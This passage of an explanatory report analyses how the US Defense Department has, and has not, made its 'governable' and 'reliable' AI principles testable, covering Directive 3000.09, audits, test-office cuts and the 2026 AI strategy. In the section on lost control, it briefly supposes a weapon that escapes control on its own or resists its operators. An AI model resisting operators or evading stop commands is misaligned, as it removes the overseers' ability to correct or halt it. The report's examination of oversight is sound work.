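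The tenet on requirements could have done the same for "governable," because contractors have to meet requirements. If a drone were required to land within 5 seconds of a stop command, verification would show whether it did. But Hicks repeated the deactivation clause almost word for word and set no such requirement. She left the details to a council of representatives from across the department, which the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center coordinated, and asked for a final plan within 150 days, or by late October 2021. The department published the plan in June 2022.

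### Worksheets, a strategy and a toolkit

The Defense Innovation Unit, which awards contracts for prototypes of commercial technology, moved faster. In March 2020, it began working out how to apply the principles, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. It released its first guidelines on 15 November 2021, Vergun reports in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*. Jared Dunnmon, the technical director of the unit's AI work, told Federal News Network that there was "a wide gap" between stating the principles and turning them into concrete actions. Companies had also wanted to know how to work with the department, according to Emerj.

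The guidelines came with worksheets for planning, developing and deploying a system. A spokesperson quoted in VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2021) called them "highly prescriptive and rooted in action."

Quantifind's *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's "Ethical Principles for AI"* names two projects on which the unit tried out the guidelines. One was about countering foreign malign influence, and the other was a health care project with technology from Google, Jenoptik and Enlitic. The deactivation clause is easy to apply in health care, because a clinic that distrusts a diagnostic program can usually switch it off and let its doctors work as before. Detecting unintended behavior is harder, since a missed diagnosis may take months to come to light. Neither project was a weapon, so neither tested the deactivation clause where stopping a system is urgent or dangerous.

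Hicks had ordered a plan with "executable and practical actions," timelines and, where applicable, ways to measure progress. It became the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divided the work into 64 "lines of effort," or tasks.

The Pathway also helped to bring back robustness, which the department had cut from "reliable." It defined "robust AI," and the 2023 directive then required AI in weapons to be robust in that sense, meaning it holds up "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing," which would exclude a truck-finder that a few branches can fool.

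In 2023 the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which had succeeded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the year before, released the Responsible AI Toolkit. It guides project teams through assessments, tools and documents from the start of a project to its end. CDAO's *US Dept Defense Responsible Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* describes the assessments as "tailorable and modular," so teams can adapt them to each project. Slides in the Defense Department's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* list, among the toolkit's priorities, showing that a weapon is consistent with the principles when it is reviewed under Directive 3000.09. The office hoped to use the directive as a "pathfinder" for adding the same requirement to other policies.

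In the worksheets and the toolkit, the deactivation clause remains a question for the project team to answer. Suppose a team has to explain how an operator would disengage its supply drone. "The operator presses the stop button" is a complete answer, but it leaves out whether the drone stops in half a second or in ten, and whether it stops at all when an enemy jams the radio. The question is still useful because a team that has to write down an answer may find that it has none during planning, when a stop command is still easy to add.

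### The two versions of Directive 3000.09

The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. It grew from 15 pages to 24 without "imposing any major new limitations" on autonomous weapons, Breaking Defense reported. The new text includes all five principles and requires any AI in a weapon to be consistent with them. Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the 2012 version, wrote in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that before the reissue it had been unclear how the principles and the directive were related.

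Many of the changes bear on testing or on stopping a weapon:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must do | "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous drones must not pick new targets on their own | No specific rule |
| Interference | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
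| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending places or vehicles with people present | Also weapons sited elsewhere, and those defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Who can request a waiver | The three reviewing officials together | Any one of the reviewing officials |

Neither version of the directive covers cyber tools. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy office responsible for the directive, as saying that other policies governed these tools and that the department saw no need to add them. The department's most detailed rules for stopping an AI system therefore leave out cyber operations, even though the Defense Innovation Board had worried most about escalation at machine speed, particularly in those operations. The department may well have good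 rules for cyber tools elsewhere.

#### Realistic testing

The 2023 text requires tests under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use "realistic and practicable countermeasures." Testers therefore have to try countermeasures themselves, such as tying branches to a truck to disguise it. They also have to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior." These requirements apply however the department buys the weapon.

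Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that "sufficient confidence" is weaker than "ensure," and counted six uses of the phrase in the new text. Scharre also called it a softer requirement. It is more realistic, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work, but the directive does not specify how low a failure rate the tests must show. It defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," so a program that is short of time has a reason to run 300 trials instead of 3,000.

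The directive tells the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability," which could supply the missing number. It also gives several offices the job of writing test guidance:

- The chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on how to test AI in weapons.
- The same officer works with the under secretary on "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice.
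- The director of operational test and evaluation, the department's chief tester, oversees standards for realistic trials and for the data that programs collect after fielding.

The second of these assignments is revealing. Three years after adopting the principles, the department was still asking officials to make them testable.

Testers also need to know what counts as a failure. The 2012 definition of an unintended engagement covered force "resulting in damage to" the wrong people or objects, and the new one refers to force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that the change would leave out indirect harm, such as damage to infrastructure that civilians depend on. An official told the group that the department had meant to broaden the definition. Both readings are possible, but it is safer for testers to count indirect harm too, since the definition still includes unacceptable collateral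 damage.

#### Ending an attack

A weapon must stop or request operator input once it reaches its limits of time and area. This rule is the closest the deactivation clause comes to a requirement that testers can check. The area limit is new, and Scharre took it to mean that the department cannot field autonomous weapons "that are unbounded in time and geography."

Suppose a commander gives an armed drone 30 minutes to search a square 10 kilometers on a side. Testers can place a target the drone would normally attack just outside the square, or reveal one in the 31st minute, and see whether the drone stops or asks for permission. If it does in all of 300 varied trials, they can say with 95 percent confidence that it breaks the limits less than 1 percent of the time. Testers need only a clock and a map to judge each trial, but to test for "unintended behavior" they would first have to decide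 what somebody intended.

The directive sets no maximum for either limit, so a commander can choose a week-long search of a whole province. The limits also don't stop a drone from mistakenly attacking a school bus within the set time and area. Three other provisions deal with that kind of mistake.

The first is the rule that operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. Testers can give an operator the controls and time how long deactivation takes.

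Another is the definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, one whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," even if the weapon has malfunctioned. In effect, this sets a time limit for stopping the weapon. The definition matters mainly for weapons that would otherwise need senior approval, because some supervised weapons are exempt from that approval. Senior officials may still approve an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop in time.

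The remaining provision is the only one worded almost the same as the principle. Before the weapon is fielded, tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors." For example, a tester could train the truck-finder to mistake buses for trucks, then time how long engineers take to fix it. This test is demanding, but reprogramming can only prevent later attacks on buses, not stop one already under way.

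The 2023 text weakened the off switch in one respect. The old version exempted supervised weapons from senior review only when people were on the site or vehicle that the weapons defended. Scharre points out that this gave people physical control and let them shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new version also exempts weapons that people supervise remotely over a network. That may keep soldiers out of danger, but it makes the off switch depend on the network.

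#### Lost communications and lost control

In 2012 the department required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and attack targets that no authorized operator had chosen. Testers could check this by cutting the radio link. The 2023 text has no such rule and mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure.

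The directive's classification of weapons keeps part of the old rule. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which its designers intend it to choose its own targets. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when an enemy jams it therefore normally needs senior approval. It would also have needed approval in 2012, so the practical difference is small for weapons deliberately designed this way.

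The difference is larger for accidents. If a coding error makes a drone choose new targets after it loses contact, nobody intended the drone to have that mode, and its classification does not change. Tests under the general rules should still catch the error, since jamming is an obvious countermeasure to test against. But under the new text, testers have to think of cutting the link themselves.

The revision also removed the phrase "loss of control." In the 2012 text, the phrase usually meant losing a weapon to an enemy or a hacker, but several passages say only "loss of control of the system," without mentioning a takeover. Read literally, those passages cover a weapon that escapes control on its own, though they probably shorten the full phrase used earlier in the text. The official who briefed Human Rights Watch said the department had dropped "control" for "technical accuracy" and because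 people had asked how it differed from "judgment."

This loss matters less because the same revision added the "governable" principle. Its phrase "unintended behavior" covers a weapon that resists its operators at least as well as the old phrase did. Neither text requires anyone to test for such resistance.

#### Retesting after changes

For weapons, the directive restores the operating conditions that the adopted version of "reliable" left out. Commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its design and testing, and the service that owns it must watch for changes in its surroundings that require new tests. A unit that moves the truck-finder from the desert to the snow would have to ask whether the old tests still apply.

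After a weapon's first operational tests, any change requires "appropriate" testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded." The department's chief tester can also order tests of each new *operating state* (a particular combination of settings) and a new trial of the whole system if the ways it can move between states change.

Testing each of Patriot's states separately could miss a dangerous move between two of them. The order that led to the F/A-18 pilot's death, for example, moved launchers from standby to ready while the system was in automatic mode. Just two of its modes, automatic and semi-automatic, and two launcher settings, standby and ready, make four states and 4 × 3 = 12 possible moves from one to another. Adding a third launcher setting would make six states and 6 × 5 = 30 moves.

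Retesting conflicts somewhat with the demand for rapid reprogramming. If a unit retrains its truck-recognition program every week and testers want 3,000 new images each time, they need 156,000 images a year. The directive partly eases this burden by recommending automated tools and concentrating on safety features. With that narrower focus, an update might make the program slightly worse at recognizing trucks without anyone noticing, unless testers count recognition as a safety feature. They should do so for anything that helps aim a missile.

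#### Who must approve a weapon

Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first review, the officials check that there are plans to make the weapon's AI consistent with the principles. At the second, they check that the use of that AI will be consistent with them.

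A weapon that has passed both reviews must go through them again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected opponents change substantially. Scharre called this requirement a "particularly consequential addition." A working group advises programs on whether they need a review, and acquisition rules must now require programs that think they are exempt to document why.

The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the waiver could not cover the legal review that senior officials must confirm. The 2023 waiver clause lacks that exception, but another part of the directive still requires a legal review of every weapon.

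Human Rights Watch found little sign that anyone had used the review process. In 2019 a spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, and in 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The process may have gone unused because the department was building no weapons that needed review, or because programs were careful to stay in the exempt categories.

### From proposal to fielding

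Suppose the Air Force wants to put the truck-finder on a drone that carries missiles. The program marks trucks on a screen, and the operator decides which to attack. Under the directive, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, because software in such a weapon may help find targets as long as an operator chooses them.

| Step | What the Air Force has to do | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Write the truck-finder's use and Responsible AI into its requirements; fill in a planning worksheet if the Innovation Unit buys the prototype | The officials who approve the requirements |
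| Classification | Document why the weapon needs no senior review | The working group can advise against the exemption but has no power to decide |
| Development | Make the AI robust and give operators a clear way to turn functions off; the toolkit can record how | The secretary of the Air Force, who may support only weapons that meet the directive |
| Testing | Run realistic trials, including enemy countermeasures | The chief tester, by rejecting the test plan, if that office oversees the program |
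| Fielding | Complete a legal review and certify that operators have had training | The Air Force's leaders, on the advice of their lawyers |
| Use | Watch for changed conditions and test again after updates | The commander, by refusing to use the weapon outside the conditions of its tests |

The three senior officials are not in the table because their approval is needed only if engineers add a mode in which the drone attacks trucks without human permission. Any one of them could then stop the project by withholding approval, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver.

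The whole process therefore depends on whether an operator actually chooses the target. If the screen shows one marked truck at a time and gives the operator 5 seconds to approve the attack, the operator formally chooses, but one who approves nearly every truck adds little protection. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also approved its target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means.

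Now suppose the Air Force puts the same program on an unarmed surveillance drone, and an analyst passes the locations of trucks to a separate bomber. The directive does not cover unarmed drones, so its rules on testing and deactivation no longer apply to the program. The principles, the memorandum, the worksheets and the toolkit still apply. The deactivation clause is again only a question on a form, even though a bus that the program mistakes for a truck is in about as much danger as before.

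### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department, in a national security memorandum, to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The new text was due by early September, as NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the department to ask how it would prevent changes made in such a "compressed" period from unintentionally harming Americans and allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

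A summary by Small Wars Journal (2026) lists two demands that affect shutting off AI systems. National security AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable," which restores the idea of control that officials had found too unclear in 2023. Contracts must also stop suppliers from disabling "mission-critical systems without federal approval." The government understandably does not want a company to be able to switch off its weapons in the middle of a war. But the supplier may be the first to notice that a model is misbehaving, and under such a contract it would need federal approval to turn the model off.

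## How far has the department followed them?

Auditors have found that the Defense Department built much of what it promised for Responsible AI, then left many of the tasks unfinished and most of the program's jobs unfilled. They have mostly examined policies, plans and staffing, and do not appear to have published any finding on whether an operator can switch an AI system off.

### GAO's survey of ten AI uses

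On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published the most detailed check, after a Senate report asked for a review of how the department was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI use. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The uses included AI agents and automatic target recognition, which is roughly what the truck-finder does.

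The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which gives these results:

| Subject | Result among the ten |
|---|---|
| Requirements that match the Responsible AI tenets | 4 said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after fielding | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
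| Oversight bodies | 9 had set one up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up |

The department did better at creating committees than at changing what engineers have to build. Under one of the tenets, officials were supposed to write Responsible AI into the requirements for new systems starting in 2021, but four years later, four of the ten uses had no requirement that matched any tenet. This affects both reliability and governability, because testers verify a system against its requirements. Most engineers would give a supply drone a stop command even if its requirements didn't include one, but nobody would have to measure how fast the command works.

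The answers about monitoring also bear on both principles. "Reliable" calls for assurance throughout a system's life, and the deactivation clause is of little use if nobody notices that a system is misbehaving. The truck-finder, for example, did much worse in service than in tests, which only someone checking its output in service would discover. An answer of "did not know" is better than "no," and some of these systems may have been far from being fielded. But the seven who said yes were describing a plan, which could be anything from an automatic alarm to an analyst reading a log once a month.

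The answers about risks may be the most worrying, because listing risks is the easiest of these safeguards. The Defense Innovation Board wanted designers and users to know how each system could fail. An office that has not identified any operational risks will struggle to decide what to monitor.

Some respondents described obstacles that they could not easily remove on their own. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the work on weapons takes place. The Air Force said that suppliers' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without that information, the "reliable" principle is hard to apply. For example, a tester who doesn't know that a model was trained only on desert footage has no particular reason to test it in snow.

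GAO warned that ten cases cannot show how common any of this is. The department had reported 378 AI uses, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. If GAO had drawn its ten cases at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent of all uses, at 95 percent confidence. The actual uncertainty is greater because GAO selected components instead of drawing uses at random.

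A small sample can still disprove a general claim. In February 2020, officials said the department would not field systems that failed to meet the principles. The department can keep that promise only if each program has a requirement to check its system against, and at least four programs had none.

### Three people and a lapsed council

The Chief Digital and AI Office's Responsible AI Division has to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring while also "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers." A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of them by February 2026.

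That is one person for every 126 reported uses. The ratio somewhat overstates the shortage, because the division mainly supplies guidance that the services and agencies have to carry out. But they depend on that guidance, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In August 2025 the department had moved the whole office, whose chief had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the under secretary for research and engineering.

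The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Officials from four components said that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance system and had trouble finding out what others did.

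The council started meeting again in the month that GAO's survey ended, so the survey may have covered the program near its lowest point. But GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026 and still found that the council had no charter defining its duties or how often it should meet. GAO wrote that the council "is at risk of lapsing again."

Of the 64 tasks in the June 2022 Pathway, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The department had therefore completed 35 tasks in 46 months. At the same pace, it would finish the rest in

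29 / (35 / 46) ≈ 38 months

or around the middle of 2029. This is probably optimistic, because organizations tend to do the easy tasks first. One of the earliest to be completed was for each component to name or hire someone to lead its work on Responsible AI. On the other hand, the tasks differ in importance, and a count of them is a poor measure of how safe the department's AI is.

GAO recommended that the office write a charter for the council and address its staff shortage. The department agreed to both in an email but gave no completion date. Both recommendations remained open in late October.

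### What earlier audits found

Two years earlier, the DoD Inspector General had examined the same office in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The evaluators had meant to cover both the office's policies and the AI products it bought and developed, but they found enough wrong with the policies that they examined only those and said they would consider the products another time. They read documents and interviewed officials, and did not test any AI system.

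Their main finding was that nobody had clearly defined the office's job. The department had ordered a charter for the office by 1 June 2022, but two years after that deadline it was still a draft. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that had merged to form the office, including the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The new drafts would have replaced or canceled only six of them. The office also disagreed with the department's chief information officer about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about which of them was responsible for parts of it.

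This dispute was mostly about paperwork, but an officer who discovers that a shared AI program is not working as intended needs to know whom to call, and can't find that out from a directive that names an abolished organization.

A footnote in the evaluation matters more for reliability and governability. It quotes the office's description of its Responsible AI Toolkit as "a voluntary process," so a project team may never have to use it.

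The office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. It objected that it had been following written guidance for its AI strategy all along, and attributed uneven adoption instead to the department's division into separate organizations. The Inspector General had no evidence for that explanation and did not adopt it. The office conceded that the evaluators had made "a credible claim" that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI. It also supplied the finished guidance, which settled one of the two recommendations.

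GAO had raised the question of roles even earlier, in a March 2022 report on AI strategy. It found that nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources they needed or the risks of adopting AI. The department's inventory of AI left out classified work, and nobody can check whether a system can be switched off if it isn't listed. The department has since carried out six of the report's seven recommendations, but the seventh, on who is responsible for what, is still open. The department issued the overdue charter in November 2024, then had to revise it when it moved the office nine months later. In August 2026 officials expected to finish the revision, along with a directive on roles, by April 2027.

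In a June 2023 report, GAO concluded that the department needed department-wide guidance for buying AI. In a second report that December, GAO found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. The department therefore could not say whether it had enough people who knew how to test a learning system. It planned to label the relevant jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish the work.

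This history gives some idea of how far the 2026 email can be relied on. The department agreed with all seven recommendations in 2022 and has carried out most of them, in some cases after several years. It only partly agreed with the three on its workforce, and by September 2025 it had fully carried out none of those. The new recommendation on staffing also concerns the workforce, and adding staff costs more than writing a charter.

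### The cut to the test office

The larger change for "reliable" came from outside the Responsible AI program. The department's chief tester, who has several duties under Directive 3000.09, runs the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. The services have their own test teams, but DOT&E sets policy and oversees testing for major programs.

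On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. He cited an internal study and said the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

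The office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number of posts fell to 30 and then recovered to 45 by January 2026, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows. The list of programs that the office oversees also shrank, from 265 to 173. Dividing programs by posts gives

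265 / 126 = 2.1 before the cut

173 / 45 = 3.8 after the partial recovery

so each post now covers nearly twice as many programs, even though the list is a third shorter. These posts include administrative staff, so the people who assess weapons have more programs each than either figure suggests. They told GAO that they had taken on more programs than before, programs in fields they did not know, or both.

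There is a reasonable case for the cut. Some former officials saw promise in it because so many layers of testing already exist, according to *Test subject Pentagon cuts target ODOT&E*. Programs left the list for reasons including completed tests, cancellations, mergers and the office's own judgment that it no longer needed to watch them. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) noted that GAO had identified a risk, not a confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops.

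That last point is weak evidence of safety, however. GAO was concerned about "undocumented" shortfalls, and an office with fewer testers will document fewer shortfalls whether or not they exist. CBS News reported that Robert Behler, who ran the office in the first Trump administration, did not think 30 people could do all the work the law requires. DoT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) maintained that the office had continued to ensure "adequate testing."

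Parts of the cut matter especially for AI. The staff who assess programs reported a loss of expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming. Testers need that expertise to find out whether a drone still obeys a stop command when an enemy attacks its radio link. The reorganization also abolished the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, although the office created new units for cyber and space and restored their staff faster than most others.

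The office lost rank as well as people. Its senior deputies had roughly the standing of a two-star general when they dealt with the services, and the reorganization replaced them with more junior staff who also kept their existing jobs. The Patriot shootings suggest why rank matters. Exercises had already exposed the faulty identification system, so more tests would not have helped, but a tester whom generals had to listen to might have got it fixed.

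Finally, many new weapons avoid the office's oversight. The department can buy weapons faster through a route called the middle tier of acquisition, and in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on that route. The chief tester's power to reject a test plan therefore does not safeguard the other 95 or so. Staff worried that the services might use the route to escape testing requirements.

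Hegseth openly described the trade-off in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that the department should accept more failed purchases so that troops get new weapons sooner. This makes sense if a failed purchase only wastes money, but less sense for software that picks out targets, because a fault missed during the purchase can become an operational risk as soon as a unit uses the software.

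Congress has asked for the analysis behind the decision but has not received it. In a letter of 12 August 2026 published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees wrote that the department had given no justification for the cut. They also complained that all the test office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July.

### Has anyone tested the off switch?

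Some testers have probably checked whether systems obey commands to stop. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and a realistic trial of an armed drone would probably include such a command. But there seems to be no public evidence of how often these commands work, for weapons or any other system. The published results of GAO's survey cover requirements, risks and monitoring, and the Inspector General did not get as far as examining the products. The annual reports, the most obvious place for outsiders to look, are no longer online.

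Part of the difficulty is technical. The department's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for assessing such systems as "still emerging." This is a good excuse for not knowing how often a system that detects trucks will fail in the snow, but a poor one for not knowing whether an operator can turn it off, which an auditor could check with a simple timed test.

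For example, GAO could draw 30 uses at random from the department's list of 378, choose a safe moment for each, and ask its operators, without warning, to stop it. If all 30 stopped in time, auditors could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 10 percent of the listed uses, or 38, would fail the same test. A use would also fail if its office could not find anyone with the authority to stop it.

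## Can the department set the principles aside?

The department can largely set the principles aside. Mark Esper adopted the five principles in a memorandum, as GAO notes, and a later secretary can replace them with another memorandum. Nobody has done that, but in January 2026 Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that does not mention them. The strategy also created a board that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law.

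### Where the principles rank

The department works under several ranks of rules, and a lower rule generally gives way to a higher one.

| Kind of rule | Example | Who can change it | Who can waive it | Who outside the department can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 238, which calls for policies on military AI | Congress | Nobody, unless the law allows it | Courts, if someone has a right to sue |
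| Directive | Directive 3000.09 | The secretary or deputy secretary | The officials it names | Usually nobody |
| Secretary's memorandum | The 2020 principles | The secretary | The secretary, or someone the secretary authorizes | Usually nobody |
| Strategy | The January 2026 AI strategy | Whoever issued it | Whoever issued it | Usually nobody |
| Contract | A company's limits on the use of its AI | Both parties together | The party that the term protects | The company, in court |

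The president can order the department to change its own policies, as President Trump did with Directive 3000.09 in June 2026.

Hegseth issued his strategy as a secretary's memorandum containing direct orders, so it has the same rank as the 2020 principles, even though a strategy usually sets goals and has less force than an order. Where the two conflict, officials will probably follow the newer one.

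Parts of the principles have backing from higher authorities. Section 238 calls for policies without listing them, so a secretary could adopt different principles but would find it hard to justify having none. For weapons, Directive 3000.09 has included all five principles since 2023. If Hegseth withdrew Esper's memorandum, the directive would still apply the principles to an armed drone, but a supply drone would lose most of the protection they provide.

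Outsiders have little power to enforce the principles. The principles don't give anyone the right to sue if, for example, a system that detects trucks has no off switch, and courts usually leave internal military policy to the military. Congress can hold hearings, withhold money or turn the principles into law. A contract can also make them binding, but only between the department and a supplier.

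### Were the principles toothless from the start?

Within a day of the announcement, critics thought the department could set the principles aside. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that the principles put no restrictions on how the military could use AI in war, and said the deactivation clause sounded like "little more than adding an off switch."

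The usual reply is that the principles guide a system already bound by other rules: the law of war, the operational tests Congress requires for major weapons, and Directive 3000.09.

This reply works well for weapons. It is weaker for truck-finding software on an unarmed drone, which the directive does not cover and for which the law of war sets no maximum failure rate. The remark about the off switch underrates the clause, because it is hard to build a switch that works in time and under jamming. But the critics were right that nobody had to show the switch worked. The reply also depends on the other rules staying strong, and since 2025 the department has cut its test office and made many of its rules easier to waive.

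### What the January 2026 strategy changes

Hegseth signed the strategy on 9 January 2026, in a six-page memorandum from the Department of War (2026). It deals with Responsible AI in one paragraph, under a heading that promises "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism." In that paragraph, Hegseth:

- barred AI models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers;
- called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications";
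- gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to set benchmarks for the objectivity of models;
- gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, or until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services;
- told the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum.

None of these orders rescinds the 2020 principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* called the principles "conspicuously absent" from the strategy. In October, GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of implementing them. The strategy therefore ignores the principles but leaves them in force. The last order could still weaken them in practice, because it lets officials rewrite the guidance on how to apply them.

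#### "Equitable"

The attack on ideological tuning comes closest to conflicting with "equitable," the principle that commits the department to minimizing unintended bias. The two don't strictly conflict, because ideological tuning is deliberate. But suppose a program for ranking officers underrates women because past promotion boards did. An engineer who corrects it is following "equitable," and a procurement official could call the correction ideological tuning.

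The department has since written contract language on this subject. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates of 20 October that put the president's rules on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into purchases of language models. One of those rules may help with reliability because it requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory," which is close to the board's wish that AI should detect the limits of its knowledge. The templates also show that the department can turn a broad principle into contract terms when it wants to, and it could also write terms for how long a system takes to stop.

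#### "Reliable"

A contract that allows "any lawful use" can be compatible with the reliability principle's requirement for "explicit, well-defined uses," because an office can have a supplier's permission to do anything lawful and still define and test a single use. The contract language becomes a problem only if officials treat that permission as a substitute for defining the use.

The timetable puts more direct pressure on testing. Hegseth wants the department to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Suppose a model drafts convoy plans, and an expert needs 10 minutes to check each one. Checking 3,000 plans takes 500 hours, about a month of full-time work for three experts. If the department has 50 such uses for the model, it needs more than 150 experts for a month each time the supplier releases a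 new version. Automated checks would help with travel forms, but much less with plans that have no single right answer.

Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers." Some test procedures are probably needlessly slow, but the order does not distinguish them from the ones that find faults.

#### "Governable"

Hegseth gave no orders about disengaging or deactivating AI, so the deactivation clause remains as Esper adopted it. But the strategy creates more systems that need the clause. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution," the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

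The Chief Digital and AI Office will measure how quickly the lead AI projects deploy their systems, and will rank a wider group of projects by "speed and impact." Hegseth did not ask for a measure of how quickly anyone can stop those systems. A project leader with a spare week before a monthly report will probably spend it on deployment rather than on ways to stop the system.

### The power to waive

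The strategy requires the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements," including the principles. The same under secretary has also overseen the Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the principles, since August 2025.

The board cannot waive the law of war or the tests that Congress requires, but it can probably waive the department's own test policies and any requirement based only on the 2020 memorandum. For example, it could probably let the Air Force field its supply drone without testing the stop command under jamming, unless a statute required that test.

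Directive 3000.09 is a harder case. It is not a statute, so on a literal reading the board can waive it too. But the directive lets only the deputy secretary waive senior reviews of autonomous weapons, and only for urgent military need. Hegseth did not specify which rule prevails. A careful lawyer would probably follow the directive because it deals specifically with these weapons, but a program manager in a hurry would cite the newer memorandum. There seems to be no public list of what the board has waived, so outsiders cannot tell which rule officials have followed.

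The rewrite of the directive that Trump ordered was due in early September, but there seems to be no public report of a new version, and the 2023 text apparently still applies. Tan argued in July that the directive's definitions needed updating, not an overhaul. If the new version leaves out the five principles, they will apply to weapons only through Esper's memorandum, which is easier to set aside.

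### The case for speed

Hegseth argued that military AI is a race, that commercial models improve very quickly, and that troops should not have to work with models "months or years old." He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." "Alignment" here could mean either agreement among the department's offices or, as AI researchers use the word, a system's pursuit of the goals people want. If he meant the second, he was accepting some unintended behavior in order to move faster.

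Delay does have costs. Suppose the Air Force's truck-finder checks 100,000 images a month and gets 2 percent of them wrong, and a new version would get only 1 percent wrong. A month of testing then costs 1,000 extra mistakes. But suppose there is also a chance, p, that the new version has a hidden fault. The fault would make it fail on 30 percent of images for a month before anyone noticed, and testing would catch it. Fielding the new version at once leads to an expected

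1,000 × (1 − p) + 30,000 × p

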